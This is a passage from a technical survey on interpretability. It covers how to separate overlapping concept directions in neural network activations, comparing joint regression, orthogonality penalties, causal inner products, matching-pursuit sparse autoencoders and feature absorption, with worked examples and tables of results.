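| 0.9 | 95% | 0.99 | 5.3 |

The true cosine is zero in every row. At a correlation of 0.72, the separately fitted directions would reach a cosine of 0.95, the threshold at which Yeh and colleagues deleted directions as near-copies. The formula applies to differences of averages. A linear classifier's direction can tilt less, because the classifier can learn to ignore variation along v₂.

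Symmetric orthogonalisation corrects these fits by replacing the vectors with the closest set at right angles to one another, without giving any vector priority. For two vectors of equal length, it turns both by the same amount until they are 90 degrees apart. At r = 0.5, each fit leans 26.6 degrees towards the other, so turning both back by that amount recovers v₁ and v₂ exactly.

Orthogonalisation fails if the true vectors aren't orthogonal. If they are 60 degrees apart, for example, the separate fits at r = 0.5 are only 22 degrees apart. Orthogonalisation spreads the fits to 90 degrees, which puts each one 15 degrees past its true vector. Adding one unit of the first orthogonalised direction would then raise the first concept by 1.12 and lower the second by 0.30.

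Orthogonalising the fitted directions can fail even for orthogonal concepts if one affects the activations more than the other. For example, if the first concept's vector is twice as long as the second's and the correlation between the concepts is r = 0.5, scaling the fits to length one and orthogonalising them leaves both directions 15.5 degrees off.

A joint regression avoids both problems. It looks for the two vectors b₁ and b₂ that bring b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ as close as possible to the activations, on average. If u₁ and u₂ are the separate fits, the solution is

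b₁ = (u₁ − r u₂) / (1 − r²),

and likewise for b₂. With v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and r = 0.5, the separate fits are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Subtracting half the second from the first gives (0.75, 0), and dividing by 0.75 gives (1, 0). The same formula recovers v₁ if the true vectors are at 60 degrees or differ in length.

A joint fit gives noisier estimates when the labels are correlated. For the same precision, it needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many examples as it would with uncorrelated labels, as the table's last column shows. If the labels always agree, no method can separate the concepts from these data alone.

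To test whether labelled concepts are independent, an analyst can fit their directions separately, then jointly, and compare the cosines between them. If the joint fit brings the cosine close to zero, the overlap came from the data, and pushing the directions apart does no harm. If the cosine stays large, the network itself represents the concepts with overlapping directions, and an orthogonality penalty would distort them. Repeating the joint fit on random subsets of the data shows how much the cosine varies.

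One can run the same test without regression by holding the second concept fixed. This means comparing examples with and without the first concept, once among examples that lack the second and once among examples that have it. If the two comparisons give different directions, the concepts' effects don't simply add up and the model doesn't apply. Neither version of the test corrects for an unlabelled third concept.

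### What can be proved without labels

Without labels, the analyst must rely on assumptions about the concepts. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) works out which assumptions are enough. It assumes that K true concepts with amounts z generate each image, and that the network's activation is e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. A method identifies the concepts if it is guaranteed to recover every amount, up to the order and scale of the concepts. The paper gives guarantees for four methods.

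PCA identifies the concepts if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the activation space. Leemann and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely in practice.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. It allows any angles between the concepts, but the concepts must occur independently, and the amount of at most one may follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If the amounts of several concepts are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so ICA can't recover the right axes from the data.

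Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) allows concepts to depend on each other in any way. It assumes that a small change in one concept affects different pixels from a small change in another, as with a bird's wing colour and leg colour. It also assumes that the network responds only to changes in the image that come from the concepts. The method adjusts the directions until the scores of different concepts are sensitive to different pixels. For each concept, it takes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, ignores the signs and scales the result to length one. Its loss is the squared penalty ‖G − I‖² from the previous section, except that G holds the cosines between these gradients instead of between the directions.

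Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) relaxes the condition on pixels by allowing the gradients to overlap if they are orthogonal, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. But it also requires the relative strength of the concepts' effects to vary between images. Otherwise, a sky split into "left" and "right" could just as well be split into "upper" and "lower".

Leemann and colleagues confirmed the guarantees on simple images built to meet or break these conditions. Only DMA recovered the concepts perfectly from images of four bars that changed separate pixels with equal strength, and only IMA did so from images of a single bar that changed in colour, width and position.

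They then used Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects with six known properties, such as floor colour and object size. They made pairs of properties correlated and trained four kinds of autoencoder designed to give each property its own coordinate. They scored the directions with DCI, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely directions and properties match one to one. DMA beat the network's own coordinates, PCA and ICA in 11 of 12 combinations of network and correlated pair, but its average gain over the network's own coordinates was only about 0.05. PCA scored lower than those coordinates in all 12, which is a reason not to impose orthogonality and zero correlation on concepts that have neither.

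Another experiment, with an image classifier, shows how a wrong assumption about independence worsens the results. Two properties, each measured from 0 to 1, were correlated so that their difference had a standard deviation of s.

| Correlation | Network's own coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| Moderate (s = 0.2) | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
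| Strong (s = 0.1) | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

ICA scores far higher than DMA when the concepts are independent, but it loses half of its score under moderate correlation. DMA's score hardly changes, but on independent concepts it misses most of what ICA could find. It is therefore worth checking whether the concepts occur independently before choosing a method.

Even the best scores are far from 1 when the concepts are correlated. Only four of the six properties determined the class, so the classifier may not have stored the other two. The condition on pixels also fails for many natural concepts, such as an object's shape and colour, and it has no obvious equivalent for text. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real data will not strictly meet their conditions. Their theorems assume that the number of concepts equals the number of dimensions, which excludes the large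 dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

### Which angle to measure

Orthogonality depends on the coordinates, as the example of stretching an axis showed. Park, Choe and Veitch explain why training doesn't determine the coordinates in language models. The model predicts the next word from the dot products between a context vector λ, which represents the text so far, and a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves these dot products, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged, but it can greatly change the cosines between the word vectors. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

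Park, Choe and Veitch propose to choose the measure of angle so that it fits the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible, as with language and gender. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one, they assume that the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: knowing that a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. One formula that then works is

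⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This is the same as whitening the vectors and taking the ordinary dot product.

The earlier writing directions, s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), can serve as an example. If the amounts of the two concepts are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, then

Σ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and Σ⁻¹ = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125],

with semicolons between rows. The ordinary dot product of s₁ and s₂ is 0.6, but the causal one is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. Multiplying s₁ by Σ⁻¹ gives (1, −0.75), which is the reading direction w₁ from the first section. In a language model, adding this vector to the context makes words with the first concept more likely. It doesn't affect the choice between two words that differ only in the second.

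The researchers estimated each concept's direction in LLaMA-2 from pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Holding other concepts fixed avoids the tilt in the two-concept model. The differences between paired words pointed in a common direction for 26 of the 27 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with each other, and so did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with most language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. The ordinary dot product gave similar results for most concepts in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, it didn't reflect the concepts' meanings at all.

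The directions also controlled concepts independently in the cases the researchers tested. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but not that of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", adding enough of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five.

Anyone who uses this method for image patches or hidden layers should check the assumption that the concepts are uncorrelated. If the two concepts in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give them a cosine of −0.5 instead of 0. Park, Choe and Veitch sample words evenly from the vocabulary because ordinary text may contain correlations between separable concepts. A set of photographs may contain them too, but it has no vocabulary to sample from.

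*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to hidden layers by replacing Σ⁻¹ with (DDᵀ)⁻¹, where D is the dictionary of directions. If the dictionary has as many vectors as the space has dimensions, this makes any linearly independent set of directions exactly orthogonal, even a meaningless one. Orthogonality under such a measure is therefore not evidence that the concepts are independent.

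*When Language Representations Interact* treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted online, shows why this can mislead. After whitening, joy words looked unrelated to the direction for sadness. Categories filled with random words looked as orderly as real ones, and so did word vectors from an untrained model.

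Park replied that the plot for emotions had left out the direction for joy. He estimated that direction and found that its cosine with the direction for sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random vectors in that space. The directions for opposite emotions therefore share something after whitening, presumably because both represent emotions.

### When one concept implies another

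"Dog" implies "animal", so one of the four combinations of these two concepts, a dog that isn't an animal, can't occur. Such concepts are not causally separable, and there is no reason to expect their directions to be orthogonal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that the vector for the general concept should instead be orthogonal to the difference between the specific concept's vector and the general one's.

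Let "animal" be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1.5) and "bird" (2, −1.5). The cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is 0.8, but the difference between them is (0, 1.5), which is orthogonal to "animal". Adding the "animal" vector to a context makes mammals and birds more likely by the same amount. A penalty that forced "mammal" to be orthogonal to "animal" would remove the component (2, 0) that "mammal" shares with "animal".

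The researchers tested this on the whitened word vectors of Gemma-2B, with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so individual pairs of words did shift.

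Across the categories, the cosine between the general concept and the difference was close to 0. High dimensions alone don't explain this, because for two vectors of equal length with cosine ρ, the cosine between their difference and the subtracted vector is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is −0.71 if the two are orthogonal. When the researchers replaced the general concept with a random one, the cosine was indeed far from 0.

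Shared words were a more serious problem. Every mammal word is also an animal word, and this overlap alone produced orthogonality even after the researchers had shuffled the word vectors. So they estimated each category from a random 70 per cent of its words, drawn separately for each category, and then only the real vectors stayed orthogonal. This control addresses much of the critique, at least for general and specific concepts in the last layer.

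Later results are mixed. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.72 between general and specific concepts, with the differences between them roughly orthogonal to the general concept. But *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found no such pattern for mathematical concepts in two language models. The cosine that would be 0 if the pattern held was between −0.67 and −0.68, barely different from the −0.70 for unrelated concepts. The pattern may therefore not hold in a new layer or subject.

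Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found similar geometry in word2vec, a much simpler method that represents words by how often they occur near each other. Words close together in WordNet appear together more often, and Nava and Wyart proved that in an idealised model this is enough to separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a model treats hierarchy in a special way, and an apparent logical relation between directions may come from the data.

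### Separating levels with matching pursuit

An SAE can reflect a hierarchy by storing only what each specific concept adds to the more general one. For example, it would rebuild the activation for a mammal as "animal" plus "what makes an animal a mammal". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if vectors from different levels of the hierarchy are at right angles, though vectors at the same level may overlap.

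The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses dictionary vectors one at a time. It starts with the whole activation, picks the vector with the highest dot product, subtracts the activation's component along that vector, and repeats the process with the remainder. The remainder is always orthogonal to the vector just chosen, so the next vector has to capture part of the activation that the last one didn't.

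For the activation (2, 1) and the dictionary vectors (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for "mammal, given animal", the method first picks "animal" with a score of 2, which leaves (0, 1), and then picks the second vector with a score of 1. Both scores are correct. When concepts overlap, the method can give wrong scores. For the activation 2s₁ + s₂ = (2.6, 0.8), with s₁ and s₂ from above, it first gives s₁ a score of 2.6 and then s₂ a score of 0.64, but the correct scores are 2 and 1.

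The researchers tested MP-SAE on artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which had three specific concepts each. Two standard SAEs merged specific concepts into their general ones, a failure called feature absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept the levels apart but gave specific concepts under the same general one negative cosines that the true vectors didn't have. Only MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the overlap within them, but it also failed when that overlap was high. The data had the structure that MP-SAE assumes, so the test shows that the method works on such data but doesn't show whether real networks have that structure.

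On four pretrained vision models, MP-SAE rebuilt the activations more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active vectors. The vectors in its dictionary overlapped more overall than theirs did, but the vectors it used together on one input overlapped less. Only overlap between vectors used together makes it hard to tell how much of each concept an input contains, but a penalty on the whole dictionary would penalize overlap between any two vectors. Costa and colleagues don't present MP-SAE as a better SAE in general, and they warn that its assumption may be a poor fit for concepts without a hierarchy.

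### How much to separate

For any two concepts whose directions overlap, the following questions help to decide how far to push them apart.

1. **Are they values of the same quantity?** Days of the week, hues and languages exclude each other, and several directions may together describe one circle or other shape. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that dozens of vectors could share it. With 24 evenly spaced vectors, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. Pushing them to right angles would misrepresent the circle. It is better to leave them alone and treat them as one concept with several dimensions.

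2. **Does one imply the other?** If so, separate them partly. Leave the general and specific directions free to overlap, and penalise the cosine between the general direction and the difference. First check on a few known pairs that this cosine is near zero in the layer.

3. **Do the data contain each one without the other?** If every tail in the dataset appears with a branch, a penalty can make the two directions differ, but it can't make them match the right concepts. Collect or create examples that show each alone before adding any penalty.

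4. **Does the overlap survive a joint fit?** If it disappears, full separation is safe. If it remains, keep the overlap between the writing directions and use a bi-orthogonality penalty instead.

Without labels, an analyst can answer the last two questions only indirectly. Full separation is then hard to justify unless there is good reason to think the concepts occur independently, in which case ICA is the better tool. Otherwise, it is safer to penalise only very high cosines and inspect the pairs that remain close. For each pair, the analyst can look for examples that score high on one direction and low on the other. It makes sense to keep both directions if people can name what distinguishes the two groups, and to merge them otherwise.

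## Separating labelled concepts that occur together

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, beards and neckties often occur together because both appear in pictures of men. Directions fitted for the two concepts therefore overlap, and someone who uses the necktie direction to edit a picture may also add facial hair. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) fits directions for all the labelled concepts together and penalises overlap between them, without changing the network.

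### Pattern-CAVs and the orthogonality loss

The method starts from the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, which Pahde and colleagues call a Pattern-CAV. A classifier predicts labels from activations, whereas a Pattern-CAV predicts activations from labels. If Z holds one activation per row and t holds the labels, +1 or −1, the Pattern-CAV is the vector w that minimises

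‖Z − twᵀ − b‖²,

where b is a constant offset. This amounts to a separate regression for each coordinate of the layer, with the solution cov(z, t)/var(t). There is nothing to tune, and rescaling one coordinate changes only the matching entry of the vector. Anything unrelated to the label averages out. But if moustaches and neckties occur together, part of the moustache stays in the average and tilts the necktie vector.

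To counter the tilt, Erogullari and colleagues add the squared penalty from the section on separation penalties:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the sum of the Pattern-CAV objectives of all concepts, and CCᵀ is the matrix of cosines between their vectors. The penalty sums over pairs instead of averaging, so an overlapping pair adds as much to it in a large set as in a small one.

If two orthogonal concepts have a correlation of 0.5 and each is present in half of the examples, their fitted vectors would have a cosine of 0.8. If we also fix both vectors' lengths at one and average the squared error over the examples, L_CAV penalizes each vector by its squared distance from where it started. Minimizing the combined loss then lowers the cosine to 0.67 with α = 0.1, 0.18 with α = 1, and 0.02 with α = 10. These values depend on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation would quadruple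 the penalty for moving the vectors without changing their cosines, so an α that works in one layer may be far too weak in another.

Some pairs of concepts need more separation than others, so a second version of the loss multiplies the entries for chosen pairs by β before squaring. Setting β = 100 makes a pair's penalty 10,000 times as large. Erogullari and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs with the highest correlations or cosines. This is risky without checking the pairs first, because some concepts legitimately overlap. Values of β below 1 reduce the penalty for such pairs.

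Training can start from random vectors or from already computed Pattern-CAVs. Starting from random vectors balances the two goals from the beginning but may take longer. Training converges faster from Pattern-CAVs, but if α is too large, it can push the vectors away from their concepts.

The researchers detect this by tracking AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the concept has a higher dot product with the vector than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Training can stop when the average AUROC falls below a set level, or when the average drop or the largest drop for any single concept becomes too big.

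### Results on faces and birds

The researchers trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, and fitted vectors in the last convolutional layer for all 40 attributes. They did the same with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in 50 classes. They controlled how often parts occurred together, giving 70 per cent of birds with a given beak one particular tail and splitting the rest evenly between the other two.

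When training started from finished Pattern-CAVs with α at 0.01 or 0.1, the vectors became almost or completely orthogonal within 300 passes through the data, on both datasets and both networks. In most runs, the average AUROC rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its starting value. Erogullari and colleagues attribute the early rise to fitting the concepts jointly.

In the paper, a concept's orthogonality is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its direction and the others. This average can be low even if one pair has a high absolute cosine, but the paper also shows the full matrix of cosines after training, which resembles the identity matrix.

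The researchers also varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on VGG16 and CelebA, this time starting from random vectors. With α between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became fully orthogonal and the average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. Above 1, AUROC fell sharply.

The collapse is probably a failure of training rather than a consequence of orthogonality. The vectors were already orthogonal at α = 1, so a larger α can't improve their orthogonality, and the loss is still lowest for the orthogonal set that fits the examples best. But when α is very large, the penalty determines almost every step, so gradient descent settles on an arbitrary orthogonal set and then hardly moves towards the concepts. The symmetric orthogonalisation described earlier could provide full orthogonality without this problem. Erogullari and colleagues compare their vectors only with ones fitted separately, so their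 experiments don't show whether the new loss works better than symmetric orthogonalisation or a joint regression.

The effect also varied by concept, which the averages don't show. On VGG16, AUROC rose most for "Pale Skin", fell most for "Young", and hardly changed for "Black Hair". CelebA's attributes form two overlapping groups, one more common in pictures of women and the other in pictures of men. In each group, AUROC rose for some attributes and fell for others.

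The loss for "Young" may come from the penalty itself rather than an accident of training. Grey hair, baldness and a double chin are also among the 40 attributes, and people use them to judge age. A direction for "Young" at right angles to all of theirs can capture only the remaining evidence of age. "Goatee" and "No Beard" are an even clearer case. A face with a goatee no longer has "No Beard", so the two directions should point partly against each other, but the penalty pushes them towards right angles.

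The Pattern-CAVs for the three types of bird tail cannot all be orthogonal. Each bird has one of the three tails. The average activations for the tails form a triangle, and every Pattern-CAV for a tail lies in the plane of that triangle. A plane can contain only two directions at right angles to each other, so to make all three vectors orthogonal, training must add a component that no change of tail produces. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because the vectors can still separate the tails well.

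### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether orthogonal vectors give better control. They fitted vectors inside a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a picture as numbers and generates a picture from them. Moving these numbers along the ordinary necktie vector added a tie, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The orthogonalised vector added the tie with much less of either.

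The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each attribute appeared. Equal steps along the two vectors may also differ in how strongly they add neckties, and a weaker edit would have fewer side effects even if its vector separated the concepts no better. A stronger test would adjust the step sizes until both vectors added neckties equally often, then compare how often each added a moustache.

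In the second test, the researchers printed a timestamp on 40 per cent of the pictures of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a VGG16 trained to recognise blond hair would learn to rely on it. They also drew a white box on half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. To remove the timestamp's influence on the network, they used P-ClArC, which subtracts a concept's direction from the activations while the network runs. They then measured accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures that all had a timestamp.

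Without correction, the network did much worse on pictures with a timestamp than on clean ones. Removing the ordinary Pattern-CAV helped slightly on timestamped pictures but markedly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Removing a direction often causes such damage, according to *Reactive Model Correction* (2024). With the orthogonalised vector, fitted with α = 1 and β = 100, the network did well on both sets. Heatmaps of the picture regions behind each vector's score showed that the ordinary vector responded to the box as well as the timestamp, while the orthogonalised one responded mainly to the timestamp.

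Most of the damage may have come from the overlap between timestamps and blond hair, rather than from the box. If 15 per cent of the pictures show blond people, 93 per cent of those with a timestamp do, compared with about 10 per cent of the rest. The ordinary timestamp vector therefore contains a large share of "blond hair", and subtracting it removes evidence the classifier needs. Since "blond hair" was one of the labelled concepts, the penalty pushed the timestamp vector away from it.

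A simpler way to prevent this overlap is to fit an artefact's vector on examples from a single class, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends. Within the blond pictures, hair colour doesn't differ between those with a timestamp and those without. The box would still be a problem, but half of the timestamped pictures have no box, so a joint fit could separate the two. The experiment didn't compare orthogonalisation with either alternative, so it shows that orthogonalisation is better than leaving a vector badly tilted, not that it is the best way to correct one.

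The test also favoured orthogonality because timestamps and boxes are separate things. The researchers added both to finished photographs, and each often appears without the other. Facial attributes are less distinct from one another.

Subtracting a direction works without side effects only if the true writing directions are orthogonal, because the same vector is used to measure the concept and remove it. For the earlier pair, s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting an activation's component along (0.8, −0.6) leaves the second concept unchanged, because that direction is orthogonal to s₂. But it turns one unit of the first concept into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 units of the second. Subtracting the component along s₁ instead erases the first concept completely but damages the second. Measuring the first concept with the reading direction (1, −0.75) and then subtracting that amount of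 the writing direction s₁ avoids both errors.

Evidence from language models also suggests that representing concepts separately doesn't guarantee that they can be changed separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models. Most features responded to only one concept, but strengthening the feature most correlated with a concept also changed other concepts. The effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and autoencoder.

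Strengthening two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that methods which optimise for orthogonality may not be finding independent mechanisms. They worked with autoencoder features, not orthogonalised CAVs, and measured the changes with classifiers on the last layer, so the result doesn't refute the necktie experiment. But it means that anyone who claims to control one concept in isolation has to measure the other concepts after each intervention.

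### Why AUROC can't show isolation

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for "directional correctness", meaning that a vector still points towards its concept. But when two concepts are correlated in the data, a vector tilted towards the second concept can have a higher AUROC for the first than the true vector does, because the second concept helps to predict the first.

The two-concept model from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the concepts have orthogonal directions v₁ and v₂ and a correlation of 0.8, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. Fitting the first concept separately gives v₁ + 0.8v₂. The table compares this vector with the true direction, v₁, on test data where the concepts have the same correlation and where they occur independently.

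| Vector | AUROC for concept 1, correlated data | AUROC for concept 1, independent data | AUROC for concept 2, independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit, v₁ + 0.8v₂ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| True direction, v₁ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Correcting the vector lowers its AUROC on the correlated data from 0.95 to 0.92, so a rule that stops training when AUROC falls could halt a correction that is working. On independent data, the true vector scores higher than the tilted one. The last column shows that the tilted vector also detects the second concept, while the true vector detects it no better than chance. A stopping rule based on the last two columns would be better, but it requires a test set with enough examples of each concept alone.

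The last column is close to a definition of entanglement from Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024). *Explaining Explainability* defines a concept's vector as entangled with a second concept if every activation with the second concept scores higher on that vector than every activation without it, which means an AUROC of 1 for the second concept. This condition is too strict to use as a test, since CAVs typically classify even their own concept with only 80 to 95 per cent accuracy, but AUROC measures how close a vector comes to meeting it.

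Nicolson and colleagues studied how entanglement affects explanations by training a network on each of three versions of a dataset of coloured, textured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. When only triangles could be red, the vectors overlapped slightly. When red and triangle always occurred together, the cosine similarity between their vectors was almost as high as between repeated fits of the same concept.

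Even the slight overlap in the second version produced a misleading test result. One of the network's classes was "striped triangles", which depends on stripes and shape but not colour. Kim and colleagues' test, which measures how the output responds to a small step along a vector, still gave "red" a high score for this class. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The score more likely came from the triangle component in the red vector.

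Nicolson and colleagues also found that vectors for concepts that exclude each other often have negative cosines, so the vector for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green". Erogullari and colleagues saw a similar effect in CelebA. Their heatmap for "blond hair" showed negative evidence around neckties, and orthogonalisation reduced this evidence. Removing the negative overlap makes sense there because blond people can wear ties, but for two colours of one object it would remove a real relationship.

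### Overlap with concepts nobody labelled

The orthogonality loss can only separate a concept from other labelled concepts. If horses usually stand in pastures and pastures are not labelled, the horse vector can be orthogonal to all the other concept vectors and still partly represent pastures.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a CAV can come from such companions. They trained classifiers for 148 objects in ResNet50 and collected pictures that each classifier misclassified as showing its object. For each object, they then trained a second classifier with these pictures as the positive examples. Although its training pictures never showed the object, the second classifier detected it with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.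 The design explains part of this similarity, because the researchers chose pictures that scored high on the first vector, but it explains the accuracy less easily.

They also replaced the background of each test picture with a random image. The table shows four ways of fitting vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative pictures per object. Segmentation vectors are trained on outlines of the object, and joint vectors are trained on both segmentation and classification. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

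| Method | Accuracy, original background (%) | Accuracy, random background (%) | Average cosine between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.09 |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4 | 53.5 | 0.21 |
| Joint | 81.5 | 54.4 | 0.06 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.34 |

The segmentation vectors overlapped most but were the most accurate on new backgrounds. The joint vectors, which were closest to orthogonal, did little better than guessing. In a second version of the methods, which ignored where in the picture a feature appeared, the segmentation vectors had both a low average cosine (0.06) and the highest accuracy on random backgrounds (60.7 per cent). Good vectors can therefore have low overlap, but low overlap is not evidence that vectors are good. The drop in accuracy may be partly due to the pasted backgrounds looking unnatural, but all methods used the same pictures.

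More data helped the classifiers and the segmentation vectors but not the Pattern-CAVs. If a pasture appears in 99 of 100 horse pictures, one horse on a beach barely changes the average used for a Pattern-CAV, but a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it. A Pattern-CAV depends on the proportion of such counterexamples rather than their number.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues see some promise in subtracting unwanted directions. When they removed the component that a car vector shared with the vector trained on its mistakes, images generated to match the resulting vector contained much less road and vegetation. But they doubt that penalising the cosines between vectors during training will help much unless many vectors are trained together, because a high-dimensional space has so many nearly orthogonal directions. Erogullari and colleagues trained 40 at once, which partly addresses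 this doubt. Even then, a vector orthogonal to those of the other 39 labelled attributes can still have a large component along the direction of an unlabelled one.

The choice of negative examples can also create overlap. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that a CAV can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice. Nicolson and colleagues tested classifiers for medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma. With random skin pictures as negatives, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using pictures in which doctors had marked the concept as absent raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent, but vectors with opposite meanings then often became the most similar. The vector for regular vascular structures resembled only the one for irregular structures, with a cosine of 0.11.

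The vectors for regular and irregular structures both pointed away from the same set of pictures without structures, so both partly represented the presence of structures. An orthogonality penalty would push the vectors apart without making either one represent regularity. Comparing pictures of regular structures directly with pictures of irregular ones would address the distinction the labels were meant to record.

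### Measuring the concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism of fitting concepts one at a time. It argues that forcing concepts to be orthogonal treats one symptom of this approach and leaves the cause in place. Pahde and Samek worked on both this paper and the earlier orthogonality loss of Erogullari and colleagues. The criticism applies to that loss even though it trains all vectors together, because each vector's Pattern-CAV term still uses only its own concept's labels.

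Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the network's target label. It first combines the labels into uncorrelated components that explain variation in the activations. It then divides each component's share among the original concepts, assigning any variation that several concepts could explain to the strongest one. It also reports how much variation no labelled concept explains, so the user can see when a concept may be missing.

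Rane and colleagues tested this on a skin cancer network trained only on pictures without an artificial microscope border. In the test pictures, they added the border only to melanomas, increasing the share that had it until its correlation with that diagnosis reached 0.94. ICON gave the border less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear classifier gave it up to 12 per cent. In a similar test with a timestamp absent from the training pictures, a CAV based on covariance, like Pattern-CAVs, gave the timestamp about 9 per cent.

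These results make ICON the better choice for finding out whether a network relies on an artefact. It doesn't replace the vectors needed to add or remove a concept. Its rule of assigning shared variation to the stronger concept, even if only slightly stronger, is a convention, and it will understate the other concept if the two contribute equally.

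## Keeping features distinct in large language-model dictionaries

CelebA's 40 labelled attributes form 780 pairs, few enough for an analyst to check the overlap in each. A sparse autoencoder for a language model may learn 65,536 directions. These form 2.1 billion pairs and have no labels, so a joint fit is impossible. The autoencoder's training objective alone determines the directions. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and either requirement can favour the wrong directions.

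Here, a concept is something that actually contributes to the activations, and a feature is the SAE's estimate of a concept.

### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built a small artificial example in which they knew the true concept directions. The four concepts had random directions at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present in 25 per cent of activations and each of the others in 5 per cent, always with magnitude 1. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly.

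The researchers then let the second concept occur only together with the first, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The SAE's feature for the first, more general concept kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when the second, more specific concept was present. The specific feature's decoder direction became the sum of both concepts' directions. The two features for the independent concepts stayed correct.

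A short proof in the paper explains why. Let f₁ be the direction of the general concept and f₂ that of the specific one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general feature reads f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁. The specific feature reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. If both concepts are present, the scores are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder adds up

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

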